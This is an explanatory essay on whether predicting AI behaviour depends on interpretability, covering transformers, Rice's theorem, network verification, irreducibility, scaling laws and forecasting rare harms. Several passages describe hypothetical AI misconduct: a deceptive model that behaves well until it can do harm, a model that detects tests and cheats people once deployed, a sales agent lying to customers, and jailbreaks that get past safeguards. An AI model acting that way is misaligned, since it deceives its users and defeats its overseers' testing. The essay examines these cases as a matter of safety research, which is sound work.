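# Does predicting what AI systems will do require understanding how they work?

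## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model has learned and why it behaves as it does. It deals mostly with neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers do not write out the steps these programs follow to reach an answer. Supporters of interpretability often defend it by arguing that people cannot reliably predict what these systems will do, that understanding how the systems work would change that, and that too little research goes into understanding them. Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on what "understanding" and "predict" mean, and each word can mean several things.

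### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition. It takes in words converted to numbers and produces numbers that stand for words. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A large language model can have billions or even trillions of weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones. They give the network a snippet of text and compare its prediction of the next word with the word that actually followed. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network produces fluent text. Developers then usually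 train it further on sample answers and human ratings, which changes the weights again.

Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt, so they change from one prompt to the next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swaps each token for a list of numbers, often thousands of numbers long. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, write out what one layer does to the lists, h, that enter it (a rescaling step aside):

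h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

"Attn" stands for attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For each token, attention scores how relevant every earlier token is and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes information from those tokens in those proportions and adds the mixture to the token's own list. The list for a pronoun can thus come to include information about the noun it refers to. "MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a grid of weights, applies a simple non-linear function (for instance, replacing every negative number with zero), multiplies by a second grid and adds the result to the list. The updated lists, h″, enter the next layer. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.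 Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

Each part adds to the lists and never overwrites them, so the final list equals the starting list plus everything the parts added. Researchers can therefore ask how much one part contributed to an answer, but the contributions are not independent, because later parts compute theirs from what earlier parts added.

Anyone who holds the model can read all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and adds that all the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. In one sense the weights are enough to predict any output, since running the network on a prompt produces it, but there is no other way to forecast the output from the weights alone.

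People lack a description of neural networks at a useful level. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, using the example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The laws of physics account for every motion of the device, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Knowing a network's weights and training rule is like knowing the quantum fields. They contrast such networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant because they had put each one there for a reason.

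### Learned mechanisms and the study of them

A learned mechanism is a computation that produces some behaviour in a network and was learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers studying image models found a unit that responded to cars and worked out that it combined other visual signals with signals from units that detected wheels below the car. Nobody had written a rule about wheels. Researchers call a set of connected parts like this a circuit. In language models, by contrast, most single neurons respond to many unrelated things, perhaps because a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap (the superposition hypothesis).

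Interpretability is broader than the search for circuits. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the field by what its researchers want to know. Some build models that people can understand from the start, such as small decision trees. Others ask why a model made a particular decision, for instance which pixels led to a classification. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. This question is the most relevant to prediction, because an explanation of how a model solves a class of problems also covers problems in that class that nobody has tried.

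Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internal parts and supports claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. Researchers might switch off one component and watch how the output changes, or record the activations from one prompt and paste them into the model's run on another. Requiring an intervention rules out many analyses, including those that rely only on a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations. A probe may show that the activations contain information about the property, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

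### Four things called prediction

When people call a model predictable or unpredictable, they may be referring to any of four kinds of prediction. The least demanding is predicting an average score. For example, a developer might correctly forecast that a new model will get 80 per cent of the questions in an exam right, even though nobody could have said which ones it would get wrong.

Anyone with access to a model can predict its output on a given input by running it on that input. (Chat software usually picks tokens partly at random, so one run shows one of several possible answers, and repeated runs show the spread.) This method does not work when a model acts over many steps in the world, because its later inputs include web pages, files and replies that do not exist at the time of the test run. Otherwise, the difficulty lies in predicting outputs on inputs that nobody has run. With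 a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power 100, or about 10 to the power 470, possible prompts exactly 100 tokens long, compared with about 10 to the power 80 atoms in the observable universe.

The number of possible prompts does not by itself make a language model hard to predict, and most of those prompts are gibberish. A program that adds two 235-digit numbers also has about 10 to the power 470 possible inputs, but its output is easy to predict because we know the rule it follows. Nobody knows the corresponding rule for a language model, and tests on a sample of prompts support conclusions about untested prompts only to the extent that the two are similar.

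That likeness fails for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input that the training data, or the test set in question, did not cover. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. When an apple has a label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not made this mistake foreseeable. Researchers who examined the model's internals found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Deployed language models receive unfamiliar inputs all the time, and users regularly write prompts that no evaluator thought of.

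The last sense is the chance of a rare harmful act. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of a million. Ten thousand test conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, while a hundred million real conversations would contain about a hundred cases. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the test conversations are typical of the real ones. If the harmful act depends on a condition that never occurs in testing, more tests of the same kind will not reveal it.

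Success at prediction in one of these senses doesn't help much with the others. A developer can forecast a model's exam scores to within a point and still know almost nothing about the rare harms it might cause. Similarly, "we can't foresee every output" doesn't imply "we can't foresee anything that matters", because the two claims are about different kinds of prediction.

### The argument, and who holds which parts of it

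Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is this:

1. Nobody can reliably predict the behaviour of complex trained AI systems from the outside, by observing their outputs.
2. Understanding the mechanisms that these systems have learned would allow reliable prediction, and nothing else would do so well enough.
3. Existing research does not pursue that understanding enough.

Therefore the work of understanding learned mechanisms should get more effort.

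A milder version of the claim about outside observation is close to official opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that how and why models acquire new capabilities and behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict ...". It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. But "often difficult" is a weaker claim than "nobody can", and the warning concerns only benchmarks used alone.

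Amodei comes closer to asserting the whole argument. He contrasts AI with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed that function. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake although it is usually accurate. He attributes several practical problems to this opacity. Because developers do not understand the internal mechanisms, he writes, "we cannot meaningfully predict" harmful actions that they never intended, so they struggle to rule such actions out. They can discover jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, only by stumbling on them. Firms keep models out of some high-stakes uses because they cannot set limits on their errors, and in mortgage assessment the law may require an explanation that nobody can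 give. The opacity also makes it hard to establish how dangerous the systems are, so people argue about the risks on theoretical grounds.

Amodei's hardest case is deception. Developers test for it by interacting with models, but a deceptive model's outward behaviour can't be trusted as evidence. He compares this to asking a person whether he is a terrorist, which may teach the questioner something but is unreliable. He also says that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of model releases, though it is arguably more important, and he urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. Amodei has a stake in this because Anthropic has its own interpretability team, hopes to turn the work into a commercial advantage, and at the time aimed for methods that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Most researchers in the field would describe the opacity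 of models in similar terms, but his stake is a reason to look for independent support for his claim that interpretability should get more resources.

Barez and colleagues provide only some of that support. They argue that whether good test results carry over to real use depends on whether the model has learned the intended mechanism, and that tests of output cannot establish this because two models that give identical answers may compute them differently. They say mechanistic analysis is most needed for finding intentions that a model's outputs conceal, for verifying that a model lacks some capability (tests can only confirm that it has one), and for safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. But they call the assumption that understanding makes systems safer "largely untested", and they do not ask for a general shift of resources towards interpretability. They advise spreading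 investment across several kinds of safety work, and they want investors to estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere before making any large commitment.

### Three readings of "precondition"

The middle premise is that predicting a system's behaviour requires understanding it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. That is a sensible target for a research programme, but it would make the premise true by definition. Anyone who failed to predict would have failed to understand, so no experiment could count against the claim. To be testable, the premise needs a separate standard for understanding. For example, a researcher could be said to understand a mechanism after describing it and confirming the description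 by intervening on the mechanism, before making any forecast about new inputs.

On the strongest reading, reliable prediction is impossible without understanding. Kästner and Crook hold this view. They write that "only such insights" into how a system works as a whole will let people anticipate its responses to novel inputs, since there are too many possible inputs to test them all. But some everyday predictions are reliable without understanding. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that a tomato seed yields a tomato plant although nobody in the garden knows how the plant works. He meant to illustrate ignorance, but the gardener's prediction is excellent, at least in ordinary soil and weather. The labelled apple is also weaker evidence for necessity than it looks, because a single outside test exposes the fault once somebody thinks of sticking a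 label on an apple. Researchers chose that test using their knowledge of the system's internals, which is valuable, but an imaginative tester could have thought of it without that knowledge.

One good counterexample would refute the claim that prediction requires understanding, such as a method that reliably forecasts behaviour on new kinds of input without examining the system's internals. Training a second, similar model and watching what it does might be such a method. Supporting the claim would require a long record of outside methods failing, however much effort went into them, at forecasts that people with internal knowledge got right.

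A different claim is that understanding is sufficient, meaning that anyone who grasps the mechanism can make the forecast. Deep Blue gives reason for caution, because its engineers knew what every number meant but could not have named its next move against Kasparov without running it. Anyone who could do that would have been a world-class player. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, also points out that forecasting real-world behaviour requires knowing both how the model would respond to various conditions and which conditions it will meet. A perfect account of the mechanism supplies only the first, so it cannot by itself yield the chance of a rare harmful act. The strongest evidence for sufficiency would be a mathematical proof, built on knowledge of the mechanism, that a model follows some rule on every input in a stated range. Sharkey and colleagues put that well beyond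 current methods for large, general systems. A more modest test would be for researchers who claim to know a network's mechanism completely to write down its outputs on new inputs before anyone runs it on them.

On the mildest reading, understanding how AI systems work is one of several things that help people predict what they will do. Amodei, though he considers interpretability urgent, comes close to this view when he writes that it is not all-or-nothing and that each advance makes people better at diagnosing problems in models. Evidence for this reading has to show that a forecaster with knowledge of a system's internals does better than she would have done by spending the same time and money on ordinary testing. Sharkey and colleagues report complaints that interpretability researchers have often left out such comparisons.

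Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, describes a "prediction evaluation" in which a developer sees the results of an initial set of tests and a description of new ones, then predicts, without running the model, whether it will succeed at each new task. Accuracy near 50 per cent on these yes-or-no questions would show that the developer has little idea how the model's behaviour generalises. Chan designed the evaluation for another purpose, but it could separate the readings if one team were given only past outputs and another were also given knowledge of the internals. High scores for the outputs-only team would count against the claim that understanding is necessary for prediction. If the other team had a complete and tested account of the mechanism and still did badly, that would count against the claim that understanding is sufficient. A steady lead for that team would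 support the claim that understanding is useful, at least for the sort of input in the contest. Whether the lead would extend to rare and harmful behaviour would remain an open question, because the test set can't include cases that nobody has thought of.

The conclusion that interpretability should get more effort can rest on the mild reading rather than the strong ones, provided that an extra year of work on mechanisms improves prediction more than an extra year spent on something else. But the argument must then also assume, beyond its three premises, that more effort would produce the understanding in time to be of use. Someone can doubt that and still favour more funding. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would still advocate giving the field a billion dollars, though they guess that it has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it would need to go to tackle the big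 problems in AI.

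## Whether complex programs are unpredictable in principle

Supporters of interpretability mostly attribute the unpredictability of AI systems to the limits of current methods. Some writers argue instead that nobody could ever predict such systems, however good the testing became. They draw on a theorem about computer programs, Stephen Wolfram's work on simple rules that produce complicated patterns, and the idea that nobody can predict the choices of a mind smarter than their own. If they are right, the argument's first premise will always hold. But some of their reasoning implies that even a forecaster who understood the system perfectly couldn't predict it, which would undermine the second premise, that understanding makes prediction possible.

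### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and its input and correctly reports whether the program will halt or run for ever. No such procedure exists. If a programmer had one, called H, she could use it to write another program, D, which takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then loops for ever if H reports "halts", and stops if H reports "runs for ever". If she gives D its own text, D does the opposite of what H reports about it, so H is wrong about D.

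Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing, though *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) questions the attribution. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing concluded that the Entscheidungsproblem (the problem of finding a mechanical test of which logical statements are provable) has no solution.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost anything a program might do. For example, a checker that could read any program and correctly report whether it would ever delete a user's files could also be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether some other program, A, halts, a programmer could write a wrapper that first simulates A, so that A's own actions have no effect, and then deletes the files. The wrapper would delete the files if and only if A halts, so running the checker on the wrapper would settle whether A halts.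 Since the halting problem can't be solved, no such checker can exist. The same argument works for every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

This reasoning can be applied to AI as follows. An advanced system can carry out any computation that a computer can, and its safety depends on how it behaves. Some such systems would be safe and others not, so no procedure can decide whether such a system is safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws this conclusion for AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any formal framework rich enough to describe such a system would leave some facts about its safety unprovable.

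The conclusion holds for the class of all such systems as a whole, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a developer from proving something about her particular system. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who say Turing's work shows that nobody can ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. That is too strong, because programmers regularly prove facts about particular programs they have never run. It also overstates what running a program can establish, since a program that hasn't stopped after a year may still stop later, and watching it for that year doesn't settle whether it halts.

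Rice's theorem also covers only behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* notes that properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, are decidable, but dismisses them because safety is about what a system does. Software engineers, however, use decidable properties of a program's text to learn about its behaviour. Many programming languages have a type checker, which rejects any program whose form doesn't guarantee the absence of certain errors. It rejects some programs that would have run correctly, but engineers know something about the behaviour of every program it accepts. A confirmed account of a network's learned mechanism could in principle provide similar knowledge, so Rice's theorem is a poor reason for giving up on interpretability.

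### Checking a finite network

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a single pass through a neural network, because the network performs a fixed number of operations and stops, and it accepts only finitely many prompts. Running it on every permitted prompt would therefore answer any question about its outputs. For prompts of 100 tokens, that would take about 10 to the power 470 runs. This is far too many to carry out, so it matters whether another method could answer the same questions with much less computation.

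In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied the problem of deciding whether any input in a stated range leads a neural network to an output in a stated range. Their networks were built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If engineers want to rule out the output range, a "no" guarantees that no input in the input range, tested or not, will produce it. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the problem grows. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists.

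Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find values of true and false that satisfy every clause at once. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU is enough to compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. "Not A" is just 1 − A. The network adds up the y values, and for a puzzle with n clauses the sum can reach n only if some assignment satisfies them all. A fast way of checking ReLU networks would therefore be a fast way of solving 3-SAT, which computer scientists have sought for decades without success. (The full proof needs extra parts to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

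Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of non-linear units stays below a fixed bound, so the difficulty comes from the number of these units. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once the on-off pattern is fixed, the rest is ordinary linear algebra, but n units can have 2^n patterns.

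The worst cases include networks built to encode logic puzzles, and trained networks may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs, so there were about 10 to the power 90 conceivable on-off patterns. Each took in the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but simulations cannot rule out faults between the tested points.

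The method worked by trying to repair an inconsistent solution and guessing "on" or "off" for a unit only when repairs failed. Often, guesses for about a tenth of the units settled all the others. For 42 of the networks, it proved that they would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property, concerning distant and much slower aircraft, held for 41 of the 45 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. That one took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million guesses. The search also turned up a surprise in 35 networks, which could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the other aircraft was far away. The networks had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers reported that this was later judged acceptable. (The program used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not quite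 watertight.)

Nobody needed to know how these networks worked. Katz and colleagues wanted an automatic method because they thought it impossible for people to reason through large networks by hand. At this scale, a solver that reads the weights can anticipate a network's responses to new inputs without producing an explanation that anyone would recognise, so Kästner and Crook are wrong to claim that people can do this only with insight into the system.

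That counterexample doesn't extend to language models. Sälzer and Lange report that every known algorithm for the problem fails to scale to large networks. Faster computers also wouldn't solve the difficulty of stating what to prove. "Never advise clear of conflict when an aircraft is within this distance" translates into inequalities about a few numbers, but nobody knows how to write "never help someone plan a murder" as inequalities about tokens. One hope for interpretability is that understanding the mechanism would shorten such proofs, or at least supply internal quantities to state them in.

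### A model in a loop with memory

Developers increasingly run language models as agents. A surrounding program, or harness, gives the model a task, carries out the actions it writes (searching the web, running code, saving a file), feeds back the results and calls the model again. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that this loop makes agent safety undecidable. A single pass through the model is a bounded computation, but a model that can read and write an external memory without limit can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem then applies, so no general method can certify that such agents are safe. The paper criticises the usual mixture of simple input tests, filters and lists of permitted tools, an approach based on the assumption that enough effort will make an agent's behaviour predictable.

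Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking an actual agent is finite too. This helps little in practice, because a one-terabyte disk alone can be in 2 to the power 8 trillion different states. A limit on running time helps more. There may be no general method for determining whether an agent will ever delete a database, but a forecaster who knows what inputs the agent will receive can find out whether it will do so within 10,000 steps by running it for that long. Forecasters usually don't know the inputs, but they would have this problem even without Turing's and Rice's results.

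So the results about computation apply to guarantees, including a guarantee that a rare harmful act will never happen. They don't rule out forecasting a model's average score, finding its output on a given prompt by running it, or accurately estimating how often something goes wrong.

### Predicting a more capable system

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a different kind of proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any human, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the particular actions of such a system, even knowing its final goals. He repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

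This is partly right, as chess shows. An amateur playing a strong engine cannot predict its next move, just as Deep Blue's engineers could not predict Deep Blue's, but she can predict with great confidence that it will beat her. Yampolskiy adds the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose developers could predict only that it would try to win.

The amateur could also install the same engine on her laptop, give it the same position and read off the likely move. She would have predicted the move without getting any better at chess. Being able to predict the engine therefore shows that she is as smart as it is only if she does the predicting in her head. The proof also refutes only the assumption that she predicts every decision correctly. It doesn't rule out predicting 99 decisions in 100, and many of a superintelligence's answers would be easy to predict, such as its answer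 to two plus two.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He grants that statistical forecasts can beat chance and that people may be able to predict overall outcomes, and he concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe. He also quotes a discussion of AI systems that are less capable than people overall but still surprise them, because the systems search among options that people handle badly. This may well describe present language models better than talk of superintelligence does. But it is an observation about some systems, and the contradiction in the proof does not extend to it.

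Chess is an unusually easy case for forecasting outcomes. The amateur knows the engine's goal, because people programmed it, and she knows that the engine is good at achieving it. With a language model, the aims are among the things developers are unsure about. Chess also confines the engine to legal moves, so nobody minds how it wins. Yampolskiy points out that many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. An AI sales agent might raise revenue, as its owner predicted, but do so by lying to customers, which the owner could not foresee. Yampolskiy's argument therefore applies to particular responses in situations that nobody has tested, including harmful responses that nobody has imagined. It doesn't apply to averages, such as an engine's winning record.

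### Computational irreducibility

A formula gives the position of an idealised planet a million years from now without anyone calculating the orbit in between. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that many systems allow no such shortcut. He calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that working out what they will do takes almost as many steps as the systems themselves take.

His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. A fixed rule gives each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some produce stripes that anyone can extend by eye. Others produce patterns so complicated that the only known way to get the millionth row is to compute all the rows before it.

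Irreducibility is hard to prove. When the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. For trained networks, irreducibility remains a conjecture. Even if it is true, it matters little for a single prompt, since running the model takes seconds, but it does matter when a forecaster cannot run the system beforehand, as with an agent that will spend weeks dealing with strangers, or when running it would be dangerous. Average scores can still be estimated from a sample of runs.

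### Whether understanding would help

Cellular automata also show that understanding a mechanism isn't always enough to predict its behavior. The rule fits on one line and has no hidden parts, so an observer can understand it completely and still be unable to describe the millionth row without computing it. Wolfram himself says that the underlying rules may be extremely simple, while working out their consequences takes an irreducible amount of effort. An advocate of interpretability therefore cannot use irreducibility to argue that prediction from the outside must fail and then promise that prediction from knowledge of the internals will succeed.

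In *The limited upside of interpretability* (online by November 2022), Peter Park compares large networks to ecosystems. Ecosystems are hard to forecast because nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter, the parts interact in complicated ways, and new kinds of state keep arising. He thinks these difficulties plausibly apply to an advanced AI agent in the world too. Ecologists can often explain a collapse that they couldn't have predicted, and he expects the same of researchers who trace circuits. He thinks the most efficient way to learn what an agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment. Where this is impossible, he hopes that simple models, such as game theory, can make robust but limited predictions.

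Beth, a reader of the essay, objected that its argument would also rule out the useful predictions people make about one another from goals, habits and knowledge, without simulating anyone's brain. Park agreed, and said his main point was that it is hard to read intentions off a brain. That is a weaker claim, about difficulty and time. Another reader, Erik, argued that knowing fine details of a model can support a coarse forecast of its behaviour. For example, researchers might find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a test environment, change its result and see the model start to cheat people. They would then know something important about how it would behave after release, even if they couldn't predict a single sentence of its output. He admitted that this example was unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out. He also doubted that running the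 model could replace such work, because a deceptive model may behave well until it has a real chance to do harm.

Park offers the Human Brain Project as a warning. It was a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain in detail, and he attributes its failure to irreducibility. A third reader, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, suspected ordinary mismanagement. He added that a neural network is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers have full access to its internals and can repeat an experiment on identical copies.

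Dean Ball's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a response to American senators who wanted explainable AI for high-risk uses, reaches a milder conclusion from similar material. Ball argues that neural networks are emergent orders, like markets or evolved organisms, because training finds whatever works, whether or not people can make sense of it. He quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who has suggested that most features in a network (the properties it represents internally) may be too rare for present methods to find. Ball still expects engineers to make these systems "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though never perfectly so. If he is right, they could become reliable while much of how they work stays unexplained, which counts against the claim that prediction requires understanding. He rules out perfect prediction on the grounds that intelligent things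 are inherently unpredictable, but this is more of an assertion than an argument, and a calculator's answers are no less correct for being predictable.

Israeli and Goldenfeld give the most exact reply to the worry about irreducibility. They asked whether a blurred view of an automaton could follow a simple rule of its own. They grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule for the blurred cells. Running the original rule and then blurring the result had to give the same cells as blurring the starting row and then running the new rule. They found a new rule that met this requirement for 240 of the 256 original rules.

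Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a block stays black only if both its neighbours are also black. Solid black patches therefore shrink steadily from the edges, and it is easy to calculate when a given patch will vanish, although the individual cells around it still look random.

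The result for rule 110 is less encouraging. It also has a predictable blurred version, but this only lets us predict that one particular five-cell pattern, if present at the start, will never appear again. The researchers found no blurred version for 16 rules, and they could not tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. So a system with irreducible details can have properties that are easy to forecast, but they may not be the ones people care about. Only experiments on trained networks can settle whether a model's deception of its users can be forecast easily, like the shrinking patches of rule 146, or not, like the tangle around them.

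## How well behaviour can be predicted from the outside

The theory of computation doesn't rule out useful forecasts of what AI systems will do, so the argument's first premise depends on how well people have forecast their behaviour so far. People have been best at forecasting averages, which developers can sometimes do before a model exists.

### Average performance from training compute

Developers track a model's training by its loss. For each token of a test text, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, while a loss of 3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5 per cent. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found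 that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers spend more computation, or compute, on training. A common form of the curve is

L(C) = c + a · C^(−b)

where C is the compute, c is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and a and b are numbers that forecasters fit to small training runs. Suppose c is 1, a is 2 and b is 0.15. Runs with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute then have losses of about 3, 2 and 1.5. Each hundredfold increase halves the distance to the floor, so someone who had done only those three runs would expect a loss of about 1.25 from a million units and 1.13 from 100 million.

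OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of Python programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. These forecasts show that developers can predict an average measure of a system's performance before they finish training it, without knowing what mechanisms it will learn.

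But a forecast of the loss is little help in predicting particular abilities. The GPT-4 report gives the example of a task called hindsight neglect, in which the model has to recognise that taking a bet with good odds was sensible even though the person happened to lose. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction.

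### Success on particular questions

An average score doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this by rating the questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5 or more" for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or working out what other people believe. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and rated how hard each answer would be to guess.

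The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical classifier to predict success from the 19 ratings alone, without using the wording of the questions or anything inside the model. They scored each classifier by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The classifiers averaged 84 per cent on kinds of question they had been trained on, 81 per cent on new tasks and 75 per cent on new benchmarks. Their predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about one percentage point on familiar kinds of question and four on new benchmarks.

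Another method trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question. It did as well as the first method on familiar questions, but fell further behind as the questions became less familiar. It also took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the first method.

On new benchmarks, the classifiers lost the most accuracy with models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because their collection had too few very hard questions and covered too few combinations of demands. They may be right, but until someone tests that explanation, the drop from 84 to 75 per cent is the best available measure of how much worse the method does on unfamiliar questions. *Scales++* (2025) has since used ratings of the same kind to choose small subsets of questions for cheaper testing.

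This method provides a sort of understanding. If a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and a model can usually manage only level 2, the mismatch predicts and explains the failure. But the explanation is like a teacher's account of a pupil's strengths, and it doesn't describe the mechanisms the model has learned. The method also covers only whether a model can do something. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for a model's propensities, which would be needed to forecast whether a capable model will lie.

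### Rare harmful answers

Ordinary testing is weakest on rare harms, because a small set of test conversations will probably contain none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by researchers, mostly at Anthropic, to get more information from the same number of test prompts. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. But answers vary from run to run, so a prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have, say, one chance in 10,000 of getting a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They can measure it by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each token.

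The forecast depends on the most dangerous prompts. The researchers first convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that among the highest scores in many distributions, the score exceeded by only one prompt in n rises in a straight line with log n. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in their test set, extend it to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability.

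For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability p of 0.0001 of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 0.001. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75. If the pattern continues, it will be about 3.9 for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000, which is a p of 2 per cent. A developer who had never seen a harmful answer in testing could then expect somebody to find a prompt that produces harmful answers one time in 50.

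Many low-risk prompts can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent. The researchers therefore forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst prompt.

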